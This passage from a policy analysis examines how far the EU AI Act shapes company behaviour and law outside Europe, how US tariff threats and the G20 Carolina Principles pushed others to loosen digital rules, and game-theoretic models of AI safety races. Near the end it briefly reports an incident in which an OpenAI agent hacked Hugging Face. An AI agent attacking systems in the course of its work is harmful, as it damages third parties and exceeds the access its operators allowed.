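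The fur rule was harder to avoid. It depended on the exporting country's trapping rules, so an individual Canadian trapper couldn't comply just by switching traps. Europe was also a major customer for Canadian fur but a minor one for American beef.

The AI Act is more like the beef rule, because it applies to each product sold in the EU whatever the law of the country it comes from. An American company can comply on its own, so it doesn't need to ask Congress for a similar law. This is also why Siegmann and Anderljung thought it implausible that the EU would spread its AI rules by making market access conditional on equivalent foreign laws. The Act may therefore change what American companies do without changing American law.

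### Predictions for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung went through the EU's draft AI rules one by one and found that they would have less influence abroad than the EU's market position suggested, because many of the uses the draft classed as high-risk were by governments or in national markets. In 2022 the EU accounted for between 5% and 20% of the world's spending on AI, and large multinational companies dominated the industry, which made the EU seem well placed to export its rules.

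| Kind of rule | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery and toys that contain AI | Likely | Too early to tell, since the EU postponed the high-risk rules |
| Hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Too early to tell |
| Biometric identification | Perhaps | Too early to tell |
| Credit scoring, education, policing and infrastructure | Unlikely, because these markets are national | Too early to tell |
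| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some products, if customers value it | Hard to separate from the effect of California's own disclosure laws |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | A ban leaves no compliant product to sell elsewhere |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the final law covered them | The law covers them, and most large American developers signed the EU's code |

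Siegmann and Anderljung also thought companies would probably extend the EU's requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity to other countries, since most of the cost comes at the start. They were less sure about the rules on training data. If the EU insisted on data that represents Europeans, companies would have to train separate systems, and would then have little reason to apply European standards to the systems they sold elsewhere.

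Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems might become a model for other governments' laws. They considered a federal American copy much less likely than copies by individual states. The federal government has moved away from such rules since January 2025, while Colorado's 2024 law uses the same idea of a high-risk system. Some other countries, such as South Korea, have passed laws that resemble parts of the Act. Companies may do little to spread such laws. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU rule, an environmental management scheme, that had spread because companies already following it lobbied for it at home, although Californian and American rules had often spread this way.

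Their predictions have held up so far where events have tested them, but the postponement prevented most of the tests, and several predictions are so hedged that almost no outcome could contradict them.

### Companies that cite the Act

The broadest evidence on companies outside Europe comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which examines what companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari's Euronews article, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that nearly half of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. This figure suggests less influence abroad than it first appears to, because it is a share of the companies that cite the Act, not of all companies outside the EU.

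| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the study | | 2,973 |
| Align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the EU AI Act as that framework | 53% | 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

Roughly 100 companies based outside the EU, or about 3% of the sample, therefore cite the Act. About 34 of them (35%) are American, and around half of those are in information technology. Hajdari also reports that one in five American IT companies in the study cites the Act, so the Act's influence is most visible among companies with a lot to sell in Europe.

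Citing a law is weak evidence of obeying it. The researchers worked from public disclosures, and a company can name the Act in an annual report without changing a product. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that companies describe their principles more often than their controls. Only 12.4% of all the companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72% reported no assessment of AI's impact. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, according to Hajdari. But this may be because companies that were already careful are more likely to mention the Act.

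Even real compliance by these companies wouldn't necessarily be a Brussels effect. A foreign headquarters doesn't exempt a company that sells AI systems in Europe from the Act, although Hajdari writes that the citing companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow it. Many of the 96 may cite the Act because they have to obey it in Europe. To find a de facto effect, researchers would have to show that the Act changes how these companies treat customers outside Europe.

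The article also wrongly gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, which cover areas such as hiring and credit. The EU has postponed them, so companies that cited the Act were often referring to duties they didn't yet have.

### Who signed the code of practice?

The rules for general-purpose models provide a better test, because they have applied since August 2025. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with these rules. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for developers of the most advanced models. By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

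Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security and accused the EU of "overreach" in the rest, according to TechInformed. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

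Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the law. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements, according to TechInformed. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company may therefore sign only because that is the easiest way to obey a law it can't avoid.

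The Commission named the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, nine days after the White House published an Action Plan that condemned burdensome regulation abroad (Kroet, 2025). The American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. Most of the large American developers signed anyway, so easier access to the European market mattered more to them than deregulation at home or their own government's disapproval.

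Whether a European rule benefits people outside Europe depends on what it requires. Training an advanced model is expensive, and developers usually sell the same one everywhere, so a safety test done for Europe also covers the model Americans use. If the test revealed a dangerous flaw, fixing it only for Europeans would be awkward. A rule that requires developers to give documents to European regulators is less likely to help people elsewhere, because those documents are easier to keep in Europe.

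It is also unclear how much the code added. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let a US federal agency test their major models before release. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that some widely available models might already meet many of the high-risk requirements.

A developer may avoid the European duties that come with high-risk uses by forbidding those uses in its terms of use, without changing its model. In 2022, for example, OpenAI didn't allow customers to use GPT-3 for applications that help decide who gets credit, a job or housing, all of which the draft Act treated as high-risk.

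### Features withheld from Europe

In June 2026 Apple announced a new AI assistant, Siri AI, but said it would not launch it on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. Europeans would still get the assistant on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. It was the second time Apple had brought new AI features to Europe late (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026).

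Apple and the Commission disagree about who was responsible for the delay in the EU. In ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple complained that it would have to give any rival assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and said that the Commission had rejected its plan to open up gradually over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman replied that the law does not stop Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption that would have kept other assistants from competing with Siri.

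The delay may be a bargaining tactic. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (Van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees it as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission and considered a delay of about five months the best case. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), an article on the German technology site mobiFlip, offers a simpler explanation. It calls the legal argument a pretext and suggests that Siri AI wasn't finished and still lacked many languages. Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones in early November 2026, although mobiFlip described the outlook as "optimistic".

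The AI Act played no part in the dispute, so this is evidence about European technology law in general, but it fits another of Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions. They expected little of the Digital Markets Act to spread abroad, because companies can cheaply behave differently in different markets and could lose a lot by opening up to rivals everywhere. They also thought the Digital Markets Act might affect how big technology companies release AI in Europe more than the AI Act would.

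European businesses bear part of the cost of such delays. The App Association, an industry lobby, estimates that regulatory delays cost small technology firms in the EU and the UK an average of $109,000 to $375,000 per firm each year. That seems high, since some of these firms have only a handful of employees.

### What does compliance cost?

The Commission estimated that the draft Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. It called this a theoretical maximum because the calculation assumed that companies weren't already meeting any of the law's requirements. An earlier study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%.

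The Center for Data Innovation soon used the 17% figure to estimate that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years, and it also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as "pro-industry". CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank behind the original study, replied that the center had misused its work and grossly exaggerated the costs. The center had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although it was an estimate for high-risk systems. If those systems make up 5% to 15% of the market, as the Commission expected, the extra cost is between 0.9% and 2.6% of all AI spending.

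ITIF still opposes much of the Act. Writing for the foundation, Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that American companies bear most of the burden because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. Seven of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's computing threshold for extra safety duties are American, and one is European. Nagrath emphasises fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, rather than a total for compliance costs. For Microsoft, 7% of revenue in the 2025 financial year would be almost $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected from AI. But the 7% limit applies only to banned uses, and the limit for most other breaches is 3%. A company that complies pays no fine, so the threat of one is mainly a reason to comply or leave the European market.

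Other lobby groups' figures are easy to misread. *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, estimates that a single large American company spends $430 million a year on compliance. That figure covers all of the EU's digital rules, including those on privacy and competition. CCIA's later *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) gives a total of up to $97.6 billion a year, but this includes lost revenue, and only $2.2 billion of it is compliance costs.

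Small companies may have more reason to worry. Helzer, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimates that a small firm with a high-risk system would initially pay €300,000 to €400,000, plus about €29,000 a year for each system. A start-up might well stay out of Europe to avoid that cost.

A large company saves more by complying only in Europe when more of the cost rises with the number of users. The Commission's study estimated that a new quality-management system, one of the main duties for high-risk AI, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. That would be a small expense for a company with millions of customers, and once it had paid for the system in Europe, it would save little by not applying it to American users. If the costs are much higher, as the lobby groups claim, and also rise with the number of users, the largest American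 companies would have good reason to comply only in Europe, and deregulation at home would let them do so.

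## Can a dominant power make others loosen their rules?

The United States can pressure other governments to copy its deregulation of AI, even though competition for investment and trade in products give them little reason to do so. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett distinguish four ways one country's policies affect another's: competition, coercion, learning and emulation. A government learns when it adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere, and emulates when it copies a country it wants to resemble. Under coercion, a government may adopt a policy to avoid a tariff, even if it dislikes the policy and expects no company to leave if it refuses.

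### When does a dominant country apply pressure?

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, asked why some financial rules spread easily from the United States and Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, while others spread only after years of arm-twisting. In her theory, the dominant financial centre changes a rule for domestic reasons, and its market is so large that it won't change the rule back because others refuse to follow. Foreign regulators may gain from copying the new rule, gain from doing the opposite, or not be affected. If they don't copy it, the dominant centre may suffer a negative externality, which is a cost that comes from someone else's decision. This gives four outcomes:

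| | Refusal does the dominant country a lot of harm | Refusal does it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain by copying | Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help (bank capital) | Markets spread the rule without much help (accounting standards) |
| Others don't gain by copying | The dominant country applies political pressure (money laundering) | The rule spreads little (information sharing between securities regulators) |

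Capital rules require banks to hold a cushion against losses. The United States wanted other countries to adopt its approach because a weak foreign bank could bring down American banks too. Other countries had reason to agree because a bank that didn't meet the standard looked like a risky partner. A group of rich countries adopted a common standard in 1987, and by the mid-1990s 92% of the 129 countries in one survey reported using a similar approach.

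Money laundering was different because Switzerland and Liechtenstein profited from bank secrecy, and strict American reporting rules could make that secrecy more valuable. Congress told the Treasury to negotiate with foreign governments so that their banks would record cash deposits above $10,000. It also let the president cut uncooperative banks off from the American payment system. These measures had little effect, partly because the Treasury opposed them and feared retaliation. In 1989 the rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws and publicly shames those that fall behind. Turkey, for years the only member that hadn't made money laundering a crime, changed its laws under this pressure. But few countries accepted the American system of reporting every large cash transaction.

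Foreign companies adopted American accounting standards without pressure because they wanted to sell shares in New York, even though the results could be embarrassing. Daimler-Benz had a 1993 profit of 615 million marks under German rules but a loss of 1.8 billion under American ones. The theory's predictions were least accurate on information sharing. Simmons expected little agreement, but American regulators had signed more than 90 bilateral deals by the end of 1997. She concedes that she probably underestimated the harm that uncooperative foreign regulators caused.

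Simmons intends the theory to cover deregulation too, although all four of her cases involve new or stricter rules. Foreign governments gain little by copying a relaxation of AI rules, and the Trump administration sees European rules as a serious cost to American companies. AI therefore falls in the same category as money laundering, where the theory predicts that the dominant country will pressure others. Simmons also expects a dominant country to act alone or make bilateral deals when the source of the harm is easy to identify, and to build an international body when the source keeps moving, as money launderers do. In this case the source is the EU, which is easy to identify, so the theory would predict tariff threats and trade talks.

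It is less clear whether the pressure should work. In finance, the United States and Britain were mostly dealing with much smaller centres, whereas the EU's market is comparable to the American one. Simmons's theory also considers only harm to the dominant country, so it doesn't cover the possibility that lax American rules could expose Europeans to more cyberattacks and give Europe a reason to press Washington.

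### What happens when the great powers disagree?

In *All Politics Is Global*, Drezner argues that the powers with the largest markets, the United States and the EU, write the world's rules. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay about the book, he calls agreement between the great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. He argues that any international scheme will be incomplete without that agreement, and that when the great powers do agree, smaller countries and campaign groups can influence how the rules get made but have little effect on the result.

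Whether the great powers agree depends on how hard it would be for them to change their existing rules. Drezner expects this to be hardest where firms and workers can't easily leave their industry, because they will lobby more instead. In his example, genetically modified crops, American and European rules started far apart, and farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups on each side had a lot at stake. Neither government persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules.

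When the great powers do agree, they can get their way even if others object. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the EU both wanted stricter financial standards, which would be expensive for banks in developing countries. They wrote the standards in small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum, where those countries couldn't block them.

Governments that disagree may also reach an agreement they can all sign because it requires none of them to change anything. Drezner calls such agreements "sham standards." Kal Raustiala's review of the book in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes them as rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect.

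Ann Florini objected in the same magazine (Cato Unbound, 2007) that Drezner badly overstates his case by treating companies, campaign groups and other states as unimportant. The EU's code of practice for AI partly supports her, since most large American developers signed it against their government's wishes. But they signed to sell in a very large market, and market size is the kind of power Drezner emphasises.

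If the United States loosens its AI rules and the EU doesn't, neither Simmons nor Drezner expects the EU to follow voluntarily. Simmons expects the United States to press it, perhaps with slow and partial success. Drezner expects pressure to work on smaller countries but not on the EU, leaving two rival sets of rules and some empty joint declarations. The clearest way to distinguish the two theories is to check whether the EU gave up a rule it cared about.

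### Summits in Paris and New Delhi

In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vance promised lighter rules at home and warned other governments that the United States "cannot and will not accept" new restrictions on American technology companies. He also criticised two European laws by name: the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which makes large online platforms reduce the risks from illegal and harmful content.

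About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's nonbinding statement, which called for AI to be inclusive, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain refused. Britain's stated reasons don't suggest that it was following the American lead. Its government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and didn't adequately address national security, and the prime minister's spokesman said he wasn't aware of the American reasons for refusing.

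At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He was also there to sell American technology. In July 2025 Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, data storage, models and applications, with support from federal lenders. The programme doesn't require buyers to change their laws, but a country that runs its public services on American AI has more to lose in a later dispute with Washington.

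India, which hosted the summit, joined an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation, so it required little of the United States and didn't commit other countries to deregulate.

### Who gave way to tariff threats?

The trade threats began with digital services taxes, which governments charge on the revenue that large online companies earn from local users. Most of the companies that pay them are American. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries with these taxes and told his trade officials to consider reopening investigations into several of the taxes.

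Canada had a 3% tax, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks and demanded that Canada drop the tax. Canada announced on 29 June that it would, and the talks resumed. Canada gained little from the concession. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35% on 1 August, and in October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement.

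India also gave way. It abolished a 6% tax on online advertising from 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. By the end of August Indian goods faced American tariffs of up to 50%, half of which Trump justified by India's purchases of Russian oil.

Britain kept its 2% digital services tax in the trade deal it reached with the United States in May 2025. In December, the United States suspended a separate technology agreement with Britain and complained about the tax and British food standards, among other things.

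Brazil faced broader demands. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff, objecting to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and to Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms. He also ordered an investigation into Brazil's treatment of digital trade. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and within a week President Lula signed a law to protect children online. In November Trump lifted the extra tariff on coffee, beef and some other foods.

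| Target | Approximate share of its goods exports going to the US, 2024 | Main digital demand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75% | Drop the digital services tax | Dropped it |
| EU | 20% | Loosen digital rules | Ruled out one proposed charge, kept its laws |
| India | 18% | Drop taxes on online companies | Dropped its tax on online advertising |
| Britain | 16% | Drop the digital services tax | Kept it |
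| Brazil | 12% | Stop restricting American platforms | Passed a new law on children's safety online |

Dependence on the American market fits the outcomes in Canada and Brazil well, but it can't explain why India gave way and Britain didn't. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of dependence from other differences between the countries, such as how much each government needed the revenue from its tax.

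The clearest concessions involved taxes. This fits the evidence that governments change taxes more easily than safety rules in response to foreign competition, although here they were responding to a threat. These concessions also do not show whether governments copy American deregulation, because the United States had no national digital services tax to repeal.

### What did the EU concede?

The EU and the United States published a joint trade statement on 21 August 2025. The United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed it wouldn't introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecom companies for the traffic they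 generate.

The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws had never been up for negotiation. Giving up network fees was easier because they were only a proposal, which many Europeans opposed.

Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country that didn't remove digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called this blackmail. On 5 December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act.

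Washington then targeted companies and individuals. On 16 December the US trade representative listed European companies that could face restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and kept the law. In January 2026 it opened a new investigation into X over Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people.

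On these laws, Drezner's prediction was more accurate than the hope that enough pressure would change the EU's position. Enforcement is harder to judge. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly delayed a large fine against Google for several days because of the trade talks, but the Commission then imposed it, at €2.95 billion. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice if officials dropped cases or chose smaller fines to avoid a dispute. The EU did postpone and trim parts of the AI Act in the 2026 Digital Omnibus, but European companies and governments had their own reasons for wanting that.

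### What did the G20 agree to?

The most direct American attempt to loosen AI rules abroad came at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Washington wanted the members to take a hands-off approach and avoid creating new bodies to oversee AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports the request to avoid new bodies. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".

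The G20 ministers adopted a nonbinding text called the Carolina Principles. Lutnick called it "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). All the members endorsed it, including China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Trump plans to present it to the G20's leaders in Florida in December.

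G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the text that the ministers adopted, contains no clause urging countries to avoid creating new AI regulators, although The Star reports that it does. The United States therefore didn't get one of its main demands. The principles do favour applying existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and limiting new regulation to problems that existing law can't adequately address. Under the principles, governments should also consider what people lose when a technology arrives late or never.

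A government with strict AI rules can accept all of this. The EU can argue that it wrote the AI Act because existing law didn't adequately cover the risks of AI. Each list of principles begins with "We aim to", and the principles are meant to be applied flexibly and leave each member's sovereignty intact. In a longer statement from the same meeting, the G20 ministers said they aimed to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles. Kratsios himself told the meeting that adopting them didn't mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*).

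This comes close to what Drezner calls a sham standard. The principles may still have some influence, because a minister who already wants lighter rules can now cite an international agreement to support them. *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that Japan's industry minister promised after the meeting to work towards using AI for growth, but that was hardly a new position for Japan, and it doesn't commit the country to deregulating AI.

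The EU was stepping up enforcement of its rules at the time. Its AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On the day the G20 meeting opened, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies obey the AI Act. By then the EU had asked dozens of companies for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

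On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Signing the principles evidently hadn't committed the EU to restraint. The AI Office's powers had begun on 2 August under a timetable in the original Act, so it would be a mistake to read the enforcement as defiance of Washington. The Commission was also responding to a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

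### Does open pressure backfire?

A government that gives in to a public threat looks weak at home, so pressure can make it more stubborn. Suppose that a tariff would cost the target country T. The target thinks the tariff will come with probability p if it keeps its rule and with probability q if it gives way. The rule is worth V to it, and being seen to surrender would have a political cost of B. It should give way if

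(p − q)·T > V + B

In a hypothetical example, T is €10 billion, p is 60%, q is 10%, V is €3 billion and B is €1 billion. Conceding avoids an expected €5 billion in tariffs for a loss of €4 billion, so the government concedes. It will hold out if the threat is so public and insulting that B rises to €3 billion, or if q rises to 40%, because conceding then avoids only €2 billion in expected tariffs. A country that watched what happened to Canada and India might well have raised its estimate of q.

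There is decent evidence that resisting a dominant power can win a leader substantial support at home. In Brazil, Quaest polls showed Lula's approval rating rising from 40% to 43% after Trump announced the 50% tariff. That is a small change, but his rating had been falling. Canada's Liberals were more than 20 points behind in the polls in early January 2025, then won the April election after campaigning on standing up to Trump. They had also replaced an unpopular prime minister, so it is hard to say how many votes they gained because of Trump's threats.

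Canada, however, fits the argument poorly. Voters elected a government to resist Trump, but two months later it dropped the digital tax. Three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, so the potential losses from US trade retaliation were too large for the government to keep the tax.

The polling firm Cluster17 surveyed more than 5,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland in late summer 2025, and 52% said that the EU's trade deal with the United States made them feel humiliated. The survey asked about the whole deal, which was mostly about tariffs on goods, so it doesn't measure how many voters would punish a government for loosening AI rules, which few people follow closely. In January 2026 the European Parliament suspended its work on the deal after Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland. The suspension shows that a threat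 can delay a concession the EU has already promised, though that concession was not about AI.

American pressure has also strengthened the case for relying less on American technology. In January 2026 the Parliament backed a resolution on European technological sovereignty by a large majority, and the French government told its departments to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service by 2027. Washington gave Europeans another reason in June 2026, when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban affected even close allies in Europe, according to The Star. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at an American security think tank, told Reuters that the administration urgently wants the rest of the world to keep using American technology, and that bans like this one make that harder.

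But a government that wants independence from American technology may support its own AI developers by subsidising them, giving them public contracts and relaxing the rules they find expensive. Mistral is often described as Europe's answer to the American companies, and its chief executive joined other business leaders in July 2025 in asking the EU to postpone the main duties of the AI Act for two years. Resentment of Washington could therefore lead to looser rules in Europe if politicians decide that regulation is holding back a European rival.

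## Does a contest for AI supremacy change the result?

A government that keeps strict limits on factory smoke may lose some factories, but it doesn't expect to lose its global standing. Trump's talk of a race for supremacy suggests that some officials fear strict AI rules would have that effect. If ministers in other countries share this fear, studies of taxes, dismissal rules and pollution may understate how far they would follow American deregulation.

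Few countries are in this race, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models it as a game between two states because the necessary computing power and talent are so concentrated. Most governments have no frontier developer that they could avoid slowing down.

Weakening AI rules also differs from weakening labor rules in who can be harmed. A country that weakens its rules on dismissal hurts its own workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an AI system can do harm far from the country where it was built. If a model runs on its developer's servers, a foreign government can at least order the company to cut off local users. But once a developer publishes the weights for download, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them.

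### The safety race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

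A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is. Both start at complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if it wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The team therefore gains from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

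As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. A further cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.01·s and still costs 0.005, so the cutting stops at s = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. Had both stayed at complete safety, each would have expected 0.5. For n teams, the general result is

s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

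Teams that know more behave differently. If each knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and it is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ it chooses s = Δ/e, since any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake it by taking even greater risks. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

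| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely here, while a larger μ makes it less likely because skill then matters more than risk-taking. However, when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams can reduce the danger because a weak team is then less likely to win. Information makes disaster more likely in every row. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies that last result. Two states compete less if they learn that the gap between them is wide, and more if they learn that it is narrow.

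The model also yields a reaction slope. For a government, s is the level of precaution that its rules require. Return to the two-team example, and suppose that country A loosens its rules, so that its safety falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and that B can see this. B's best reply is

s_B = (1 + s_A)/3

so B drops from 0.5 to about 0.43. The slope is one-third, which is positive but well short of a full match.

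Reducing enmity doesn't weaken this response. At e = 0.5 the slope is two-thirds, because B would now benefit from a safe victory by A but loses that benefit if A becomes reckless, which gives B more reason to win the race itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes what looks like a related motive, the "Saviour's Trap", among rivals that invest unequally in safety research.

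### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Everything above depends on safety slowing a team down. If a unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, both teams in the first example, where neither knows anything about capabilities, would choose complete safety.

The payoffs matter just as much. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. If a disaster were worth −1 instead of 0, the two teams in the first example would again choose complete safety. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The payoff has no term for disaster, so both countries predictably cut safety to the minimum.

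*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, varies the harm a disaster would cause. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to reach AGI first. If either or both accelerate, the two countries share the harm.

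In an invented example, reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first. These are its expected payoffs:

| Shared cost | Its own pace | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Normal | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

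When the shared harm is 10, the country accelerates whatever its rival does, so its reaction slope is zero and deregulation by the rival doesn't change its choice. When the shared harm is 30, the country does best by matching its rival's pace. Greater harm therefore makes mutual restraint possible, but each country's restraint then depends on the other's.

The copying depends on the assumption that one reckless country is enough to cause all the shared harm. If a second reckless country added another 25 in harm, a country whose rival had accelerated would get 5 by following and 10 by holding back, so it would hold back. Abraham and colleagues mention that this change could alter the outcome.

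Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking. If states consider losing control of the AI bad enough, each prefers to pause even while the other races. If they consider it less bad, both may race, both may wait for a signal that the other will pause, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but their model still allows for a race under a range of conditions.

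*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race when the danger is low and may pace themselves when it is high. Even then, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, because only the leading model creates risk. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased models can do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more pessimistic, finding that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

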